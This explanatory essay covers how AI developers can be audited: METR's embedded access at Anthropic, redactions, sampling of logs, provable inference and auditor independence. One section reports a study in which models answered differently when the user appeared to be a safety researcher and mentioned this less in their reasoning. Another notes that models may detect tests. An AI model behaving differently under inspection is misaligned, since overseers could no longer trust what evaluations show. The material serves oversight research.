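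*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives the terms in more detail. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

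Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't make its examiners leave, whereas METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Access also doesn't help much if evaluators can't use it well. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

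### Eleven weeks of looking at AI research

By the time Anthropic announced these terms, METR had spent two months on a larger assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. That adds up to roughly 140 working days, compared with 18 for the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

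The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on staffing and computing power for each kind of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. It also saw the date each model became available to most employees. Brinsa considers these among the most useful dates in the assessment because they put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

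METR saw far more of Anthropic's records than in the pilot, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR had less access to Anthropic's models than in the pilot, because it didn't ask to try the unreleased ones and Anthropic didn't offer.

Most of the team agreed with the estimate that the pace had doubled, though only for well-specified tasks, and part of the evidence is public. METR compared how quickly a combined benchmark score grew before and after October 2025 and found that growth was 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about how to do the analysis, and other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

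When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: the figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. METR was much more confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

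In interviews, staff suggested possible reasons for the speed-up. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. An auditor who had only talked to staff might have reached an estimate six times too high.

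### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, which covers much more than the categories it described in October. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz points out that the redacted material included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. The public therefore knows that METR found no clear obstacle to further acceleration, but can't see how it reached that view.

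METR had secured the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It stated at the top of its report that most of the key evidence was missing, included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and added notes in the text where other redactions mattered. METR admitted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

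In one sense, the assessment was an advance. A year earlier, METR had been reading a company's documents and sending it questions. Now it had internal data of a kind it said no developer had offered before, and more access than it had expected. It also published conclusions that Anthropic can't have entirely welcomed, including that the company might already have crossed its own threshold in July.

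Brinsa emphasises that although METR controlled its methods and conclusions, Anthropic controlled the evidence, so the public couldn't check the verdict. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR reported Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

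Anthropic's reason is believable, since a detailed account of why research has sped up would help others speed up their own. But a company could give the same reason for hiding something embarrassing. The main protection is that METR was free to publish its overall conclusions. The redactions could make those conclusions harder to check, but Anthropic couldn't use them to reverse an unfavourable one.

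How much the public loses from a redaction also depends on the kind of evidence. If METR reported that a test log was dated 3 March, few people would need to see the log. But much of the hidden evidence here had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they can't see it. Audits of conduct should often suffer less from redaction than this assessment did, because many of their findings are about plain facts, such as whether a test came before a release.

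### Access the developer can't refuse

METR saw only what the companies agreed to show it, and both the pilot and the assessment let the companies withhold things. Regulators and courts don't have to rely as much on consent.

In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena METR's full assessment and whatever else Anthropic knows about the subject.

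Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models. If those aren't enough to determine whether a developer complied, the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. A developer couldn't simply decline requests from an outside auditor appointed this way. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires large online platforms to undergo annual independent audits, with fines of up to 6% of their yearly turnover.

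Lawsuits can produce evidence through discovery, in which each side has to give the other material relevant to the case. This is how authors who sued Anthropic learned where it had obtained books. But judges often order the parties to keep this material confidential, so the public may see only the parts that lawyers and judges quote in open court. If the parties settle, discovery usually stops.

Compulsory powers have other limits. When the FTC issues a subpoena in an investigation, it can ask only about conduct that might violate a law it enforces. It can also demand information for broader studies, as it did in January 2024 from companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, but either way it generally can't publish a company's confidential documents. People are also more guarded under a subpoena. An engineer who would tell a METR researcher over lunch that the team had stopped using a test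 will probably answer the FTC through a lawyer. An embedded evaluator may therefore learn things that a regulator wouldn't know to ask about, though a regulator can obtain information that a company would never share voluntarily.

Outsiders can also test a public model without asking anyone. But the company's terms may forbid some kinds of testing, so a researcher who tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice could lose their account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues propose that developers commit to a legal and a technical safe harbour. The legal one would protect researchers from lawsuits if they test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing the flaws they find. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension. To keep impostors out, universities or other trusted bodies could vet the researchers.

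Some companies already run access programmes for researchers, but the proposal argues that these are a poor substitute because they aren't independent of the company's interests. A researcher with a safe harbour could choose the questions and publish all the answers. However, the researcher would still have only black-box access, so they might discover that a model is dangerous, but not that managers knew about it.

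### Reading rooms, secure computers and two versions of a report

Several compromises let an auditor examine sensitive evidence without taking it away. The simplest is a reading room. In 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it agreed that the authors' representatives could inspect its training data at its San Francisco office, on a secured computer with no internet connection. The representatives could take notes, but they couldn't bring phones or copy the data.

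This works well for contracts and payslips, which a person can read. Training data is far too large to read, so the auditor also needs software to search it. In a secure computing environment, the auditor writes a program, the developer's machines run it on the private files, and the auditor receives only the result. For example, an auditor could search for 1,000 disputed books and receive a list of those in the data.

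The same idea works for a model's weights. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" for access that lets an auditor run any process on a model but not copy it. The environment can help prevent copying by limiting how much data leaves. If it lets out at most one gigabyte a day, stealing an 810-gigabyte model would take more than two years.

When the developer runs the environment, the auditor depends on the developer to preserve saved work and provide the right files. In November 2024, lawyers for the *New York Times*, which was also suing OpenAI, told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased work that the newspaper's experts had saved on a machine OpenAI provided. The lawyers didn't think it was deliberate. OpenAI denied deleting any evidence and blamed a change of settings that the newspaper's side had requested. An auditor can reduce this risk by keeping an independent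 copy of the search programs and results, if the rules allow it. The auditor also has to confirm that the files on the machine are the ones the developer used, perhaps with the hashes described earlier.

An audit report can have two versions, a full one for a regulator and a summary for everyone else. The regulator can then compare them and object if the summary leaves out something important, as Anthropic's public report did in August. This works only if the regulator has staff with the time and expertise to understand the full report. A company may also worry that its secrets will leak from a government office or be released under freedom of information laws, though these laws usually exempt trade secrets.

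Some secrets also lose their value. A training method that would help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later. An auditor could agree to a date on which each redaction expires unless the developer gives a new reason to keep it. The redacted material would come out too late to affect a release, but the auditor would know from the start that others would eventually check the work.

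An auditor can tell readers which findings would stand on the public evidence alone, so that even a reader who distrusts the auditor could accept those findings. Suppose a developer promised to test a model before release and to have its board review the results. The auditor might report that dated test logs in the appendix confirm the developer kept the first promise, while the finding on the second relies on board minutes that the developer redacted as legally privileged.

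## Whether the evidence shown is typical

Even when a developer redacts nothing and every document and test result is genuine, the evidence an auditor sees may not be typical. The developer may have picked its best records. Its staff may be more careful while the auditor is there, or it may run its product differently during the audit. The model may also answer an auditor differently than it would an ordinary user, even if nobody at the developer intends it to.

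### Choosing the best of many results

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one, and the site turns the votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that the site let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions tested between January and March 2025 by Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, 10 by Google and none by academic laboratories.

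To see how much this could matter, they entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a gap of 17 is ordinary luck, but a developer that can withdraw scores gets to keep the lucky one. With that margin, the standard deviation σ of the luck is about 10 points. The best of 27 identical entries would score on average

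true score + 2.0σ ≈ true score + 20

Private versions usually differ, which increases the possible gain from choosing among them. Two versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Some of this gain is legitimate, because the developer may release a better version. The part due to luck should shrink as the released model receives more votes.

The leaderboard's operators disputed the study, saying that any developer could submit more models for testing and that publishing scores for models the public couldn't use made no sense. Several of the researchers disclosed that they had a stake. They worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after one of those models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. The operators' point about unreleased models is reasonable if the leaderboard only helps people choose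 a chatbot. But anyone who uses a score as evidence about a developer needs to know how many models the developer tested to get it.

Developers can also make a test result less typical of a model's general performance by training for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's fine-tuning from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefit on other tasks was limited.

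An auditor can avoid most selection bias by choosing the sample. Where only the developer can run the tests, the auditor can ask the developer to register each test before running it, so that bad results can't be quietly dropped.

### Behaving differently under inspection

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected when a car was undergoing an emissions test. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test but cut them back on the road, where some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

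Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year, then confessed in September 2015 after US regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 models. Repeating the laboratory test wouldn't have exposed the discrepancy, because the software would have detected the test every time.

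A company can also adapt to an inspection without any special software. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements, which Japanese regulators were searching for scams. Meta found out which keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam ads that came up. The regulators' searches then made Meta look better at removing scams than it was.

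A company that knows the audit questions may need to change only a few answers to pass. Suppose an auditor compares a model's approval rates for two groups of 200 people, and the gap is one percentage point over the limit. Godinot and colleagues show that altering two of the 400 answers (0.01 × 200) is enough. The auditor can include some questions whose true answers they already obtained through an ordinary account. But with 50 such questions, the auditor would catch the two alterations only about 22% of the time (1 − (1 − 2/400)⁵⁰), even if the company can't tell which questions they are.

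One solution is to make the company answer a much larger set of questions, then use a cryptographic technique that lets the auditor read 400 of the answers without the company learning which ones. To be fairly sure of passing, the company has to falsify enough answers to cover whichever 400 the auditor chooses. That takes many more than two false answers, so the auditor is more likely to catch one. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes instead that an auditor who knows roughly what answers to expect should look for sets of answers that seem unlikely. This works only if the company doesn't know exactly what the auditor expects.

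Both methods were designed for models that make simple decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They would be harder to apply to a chatbot, which can give two different answers to the same question even when the developer is being honest.

### When the model recognises the person asking

AI models sometimes respond differently depending on who is asking. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues describe an experiment that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, published in August 2026. They gave Claude the same tasks and changed only the supposed user's identity, including name, email address and job.

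The study used 280 identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields, and 70 invented members of the US public. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chances of solving hard problems, grade other answers, and respond to borderline harmful requests. Each task had about 100 items per identity.

The average effects were small. With the well-known AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and 1.5 points less confident of solving the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a 10-point scale, and it refused borderline requests about as often. But some people had a much larger effect. Safety researchers made up 23 of the 280 identities but 8 of the 10 with the largest effects, and for one of them Claude's confidence in its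 own behaviour fell by 5 points.

The researchers then compared the safety researcher with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. In 22 of the models, confidence was lower with the safety researcher, and for 16 the difference was statistically significant. The effect wasn't consistently larger or smaller in newer models, but most of them mentioned the user less often in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 mentioned the user in 64% of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%, compared with under 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models tested. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception, at 63%. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field."

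A shift of one or two points will rarely change an audit's conclusion. The tasks also mostly asked for judgements or self-assessments, and several pilot tasks with more objective questions showed no effect. But the people who produced the largest shifts are the kind who would audit a model's safety. An auditor can repeat some tests from ordinary accounts and report any difference, but can no longer reliably tell from the model's reasoning whether it recognised them.

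A model may also detect that it is being tested. Anthropic gives this as a reason to be cautious about applying the results of its own automated audits to real use.

### What 3,000 clean conversations show

An auditor can avoid much of this problem by studying real users' past conversations with the model. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that auditors need a way to sample a model's behavior when it hasn't detected that they are watching.

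Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 conversations at random from a developer's logs and finds no violation of a certain rule. If the true rate of violations is p, the chance of a sample this clean is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For a clean sample of n conversations, the limit is roughly 3/n.

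Finding no violations in a sample of conversations is less reassuring when the model is very popular. If the auditor can conclude only that the violation rate is below 0.1%, a model with 100 million conversations a day could still have almost 100,000 violations daily. To lower that limit to one in a million, the auditor would need about three million conversations with no violations.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation. An auditor who notices only half of them has to double the limit to 0.2%. A low overall rate can also hide a high rate in one product. If 1% of the conversations come from an app for children, the sample will contain about 30 of them, and 30 clean conversations show only that the app's rate is below about 10%. The auditor should draw a separate, larger sample from any especially important product.

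Above all, the sample has to be drawn at random from complete logs. If 2% of conversations are missing, all of those missing conversations could be violations, so the upper limit on the violation rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.1%. Conversations may be missing for an innocent reason, since some business customers have agreements under which the developer keeps no logs.

Auditors can check these conditions to some extent. The developer can commit to a list of conversations by giving the auditor a hash of it, as with training records, before the auditor picks entries at random. The auditor can also have conversations through ordinary accounts and look for them in the logs. If 2% of conversations were missing at random, an auditor who looked for 150 of their own would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. If the developer deleted only violations, the auditor could detect this only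 if their own conversations included some.

Questions written by the auditor can't replace this sample if the company or the model can tell them apart from ordinary use. Suppose it recognises a share r of the auditor's questions and behaves perfectly on those. After 3,000 clean answers, the limit on the violation rate is

0.1% / (1 − r)

The limit is 1% if r is 90%, but there is no limit if r is 100%, however many clean answers there are.

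### Privacy, and problems nobody has had yet

The main drawback of sampling logs is that it intrudes on users' privacy, because most people don't expect a stranger to read their conversations. The developer can remove names first, but people often describe their lives in enough detail to identify themselves.

Software can read the conversations instead and show the auditor only totals. Clio, a tool Anthropic introduced in 2024, groups similar conversations and shows staff a summary of each group, leaving out groups that are too small. This protects individuals but could also leave out a rare violation. A better compromise for an audit might be to have software flag suspicious conversations and a person read those, plus a small random sample of the others to estimate how many violations the software missed.

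Another objection, from Steinhardt, is that sampling past use "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen." A new model has no usage logs, and an old one may behave differently once a developer connects it to new tools. If the concern is a catastrophe that has never happened, the logs will show no problem until it happens.

Logs are a poor way to predict danger, and auditors still need artificial tests for that. But an auditor examining a developer's conduct mostly asks what has already happened, and records are the right evidence for whether a company kept its promises last year.

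*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes monitoring deployed systems continuously to estimate the risk that they are violating a rule as users and data change. This could help people notice new kinds of problems sooner, although somebody would still have to experience each one first.

### Unannounced checks

An auditor who gives no warning leaves the developer less time to prepare. To check raters' wages, the auditor could choose 50 raters in the morning and ask for last week's payslips by the afternoon. To check the model, the auditor could use an ordinary account without telling the developer.

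Auditors can check a developer's records only if the developer agrees in advance or a regulator has the power to order the checks. Surprise visits also interrupt people's work, and the only person who understands a record may be on holiday, so a slow response is weak evidence that the developer is hiding something.

Realistic conditions can also make results less precise. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union began requiring emissions tests on the road as well as in the laboratory, starting with new types of car in September 2017. Traffic, hills and weather affect the results, so the EU initially let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Similarly, testing a chatbot through its public app is more realistic, but the app's memory and personalisation make the tests harder to repeat.

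### Changing the model after the audit

An accurate audit can quickly go out of date if the company replaces its model. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, examine what an auditor can still guarantee in that case. They assume the new model has to give the same answers to the questions the auditor asked, since the auditor could ask them again.

Suppose a lender's model makes decisions about 20,000 people in one group. An auditor queries it about 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and it approves 30%, which is a very good estimate of its approval rate for the whole group. But the lender could then switch to a model that repeats those 10,000 answers and rejects everyone else, which would lower the group's approval rate to 15%. If the new model instead approved everyone else, the rate would be 65%.

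Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if every model that fits the recorded answers has nearly the same fairness gap. This is possible when the auditor knows that the model is simple. For example, if a lender approves everyone above some income, an approval at $40,001 and a rejection at $39,999 determine almost every other decision. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) extends the idea to several groups, using queries that don't reveal the model's individual predictions, which makes the model harder for an auditor to copy.

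More flexible models are harder to audit. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if a model could fit any set of answers, no strategy for choosing questions works better than choosing them at random, because one answer gives no information about the others. Their proof concerns yes-or-no decisions, but large language models are extremely flexible, so choosing questions carefully probably can't stop a chatbot's developer from changing how it behaves on questions the auditor didn't ask. The auditor needs some other way to check that the model hasn't changed.

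### Proving which model answered

Outsiders sometimes test a different model from the one the public gets. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one people could download.

Comparing answers is an unreliable way to detect whether a provider has substituted one model for another. *AgentProv* (2026) points out that instructions added by an honest provider can change a model's wording enough to produce a false positive.

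Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) describes a cryptographic alternative called FlashProve. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach a zero-knowledge proof to each reply, which shows that those weights produced the reply without revealing the weights themselves. An outside evaluator could use these proofs to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers are using.

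Anthropic tested FlashProve, its system for proving which AI model produced an answer, on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about nine seconds on a single chip, and checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. But producing a proof requires 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally, so a developer could hardly attach one to every reply.

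An auditor could ask for proofs of a random sample of replies. If a developer secretly used a different model for 1% of its replies, proofs for 300 randomly chosen replies would expose it about 95% of the time, provided the developer didn't know beforehand which replies the auditor would choose. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could produce proofs for 300 replies of about 1,000 tokens each in roughly 47 minutes. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) describes methods that need less computation but give weaker guarantees. One is about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method available to its authors.

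FlashProve is still a prototype, which Anthropic describes as "intermediate progress". The team wrote formal proofs of the system's security, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, notes that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code match. Someone has to check that by hand. An auditor would also have to examine the filters and standing instructions around the model, which can change its behaviour without changing its weights.

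Using the same model in testing and deployment doesn't guarantee the same behaviour. Volkswagen could have passed a check for matching software, because its cars ran the same software in the laboratory and on the road, but that software lowered emissions when it detected a test.

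## Who pays and chooses the auditor

An auditor with strong evidence of a breach may still decide not to report it, because the developer could hire someone else next year or stop sharing its models, or because the engineer at fault could be a friend. The eighth condition, that the auditor is free to report, therefore depends on who pays and chooses the auditor as well as on what the contract says about publication.

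### Four ways to be independent

An auditor can be independent of a developer in four ways:

- In money, if reporting a breach wouldn't cost the auditor income. Income here includes fees, donations from the developer's investors, free services and any other business between the two.
- In appointment, if someone other than the developer picks the auditor and decides when to replace them.
- In career and social ties, if the auditor has no close friends, relatives or recent colleagues at the developer and isn't hoping for a job there.
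- In publication, if the auditor decides what the report says and when it comes out.

Auditors are often independent of a company in some ways but not others. A nonprofit that takes no money from the company can still lose its access after a critical report. A government inspector whom the company can't dismiss may hope to work for it one day.

The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing in 2000 and about $27 million for other services. When an Andersen specialist objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen stopped him advising on the account. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million. Its fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partners who handled the account depended on it far more than the firm did, so an auditor's size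 is not much protection against pressure from a client.

The incentives can be put in a simple formula. Suppose an honest report raises the chance that the client drops the auditor by q, which would cost the auditor F in future income. A false report brings a chance d of getting caught, at a cost of L. An auditor who cared only about money would report honestly if

dL > qF

This description is too cynical, because most auditors also care about doing the job properly. But it does suggest two ways to get more honest reports, by making false ones riskier for auditors and by reducing what auditors lose when they write honest ones.

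### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tried both at once. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the plant's air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution regulator. On paper, the rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed inaccurate reports.

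Even so, regulators, auditors and people at the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and reporting figures for them anyway.

The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system with four parts:

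1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.

2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said.

3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.

4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

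The colleges also took readings at some plants in the ordinary system without telling the auditors. At those plants, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked suspicious. Under the new system, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%.

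In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants in the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come only from attracting more honest firms.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They faced the most severe penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator reserved those penalties for plants far above the limit.

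The researchers introduced the four parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though they found some weaker evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without the repeat visits, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants chose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win more business. The study shows that certification and compulsory rotation weren't enough, since Gujarat already had both.

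### What carries over to AI developers

The basic lesson should apply to AI, though the details are harder to copy, because a developer that can choose and drop its auditor has the same power over the auditor as a factory owner does.

AI auditing has very few potential clients and very few qualified auditors. Six developers signed the White House accord, compared with 473 plants in the experiment. If each of the six hosted as many embedded evaluators as Anthropic has from METR, they would need 36 in total, and METR has only about 35 employees, including office staff. Anyone qualified could also earn far more building models than auditing them.

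Assigning auditors at random does less to keep them independent when so few organisations are qualified. If a regulator picks one of three at random each year, a developer has a one in three chance of keeping its current auditor, and it can try to stay on good terms with all three.

AI auditors also have no equivalent of a pollution meter. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, so a large and repeated difference between their readings was suspicious. Cotra sees no settled methods for assessing the risk of losing control of AI, so two honest experts might reach opposite conclusions about it. Paying them for agreement could do harm, because each would have a reason to guess the other's conclusion.

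A second auditor can recheck many facts about a developer's conduct by looking at the same payslip, test log or book receipt, and should reach the same finding. If the second auditor rechecked a random 20% of such findings, and the first auditor had falsified five of them, the chance of exposure would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). This check only works if the developer has to show both auditors the same records.

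### How current arrangements compare

| Auditor or evaluator | Money | Appointment | Ties | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Donations, plus free use of companies' models | Anthropic invited it and can end the arrangement | Strong social ties to AI companies | No veto under the October terms, but some redactions |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Anthropic pays | Anthropic chose it | Accenture is a major user of Anthropic's products | No agreed standards for what it must report |
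| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | The government runs it, but it has relied on companies' cooperation | It recruits from the same small field | It publishes results, but answers to ministers |

METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It also makes "significant" use of free tokens, the units in which companies sell access to their models.

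METR's freedom to publish has varied from one piece of work to the next. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, though it redacted nothing and their conclusions didn't change. On 5 November, METR published its assessment of AI-accelerated research, from which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. A summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. METR (2026) drafted it, and Anthropic had a chance to edit it before METR approved the final text. METR had taken on the review and carried out the tests before Anthropic announced its more generous terms in October, so someone who knew only those terms would overestimate how free METR had been.

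According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least a billion dollars over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work, testing models and their safeguards. Embedded evaluators can also check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments.

Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In October, Anthropic wrote that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture would probably survive without Anthropic's money, but Anthropic both pays Accenture and supplies the tools it works with, which falls short of that standard. Arthur Andersen's other business with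 Enron, whose accounts it audited, created a similar problem.

Evaluators can do honest work even when the company they evaluate pays them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks evaluators should charge their clients a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as grants and investments from companies Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company can't work on its evaluation. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a client that dislikes a report can still hire a different evaluator next time.

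Government institutes are the auditors least financially dependent on developers, because no developer can cut their budgets. UK AISI has built one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world since November 2023, and it tests some models before release. But most of its published work covers what models can do. It may also face political pressure, since a minister who wants AI companies to invest in Britain might not welcome a damaging report about one of them.

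### Can METR be a check on Anthropic?

The harshest criticism of these arrangements is the blogger SE Gyges's essay *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published days after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check, mainly because the two organisations are too close. The essay quotes METR's own disclosure that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

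Some auditors have personal or professional ties to AI developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

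Gyges makes three further objections:

- METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars, even if it would never sell them. Some of its other funding also has an indirect link to Anthropic. METR received ten million dollars from a programme at RAND, a research organisation. The money for that programme came from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.
- METR is far too small to keep track of a company with thousands of employees.
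- Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

The funding link seems the weakest of these. Gyges suspects that the RAND money was meant for METR but admits having no proof, and it isn't obvious that the donors would want a lenient report. The tokens matter more, because METR would struggle to do its research without access to the best models. In the formula above, that access is part of F. As for size, 35 people can't follow everything Anthropic does, but a small team can check a narrow claim by sampling records.

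The point that access can be revoked is much harder to answer. METR can publish its conclusions, but it can't make Anthropic give it access again afterward.

Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, objects to embedding itself. She told Krywko that putting auditors alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", meaning that the auditors would gradually adopt the company's point of view. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, described auditors who get a badge and a desk, enjoy the Friday drinks and end up with colleagues they don't want to criticise. We can't tell from the Gujarat study whether better incentives would prevent this, because its auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. A partial solution would be for some of the auditor's staff to work at the company while others, who never go there, write the verdict. The staff writing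 the verdict would be less attached to the company, but would also understand it less well.

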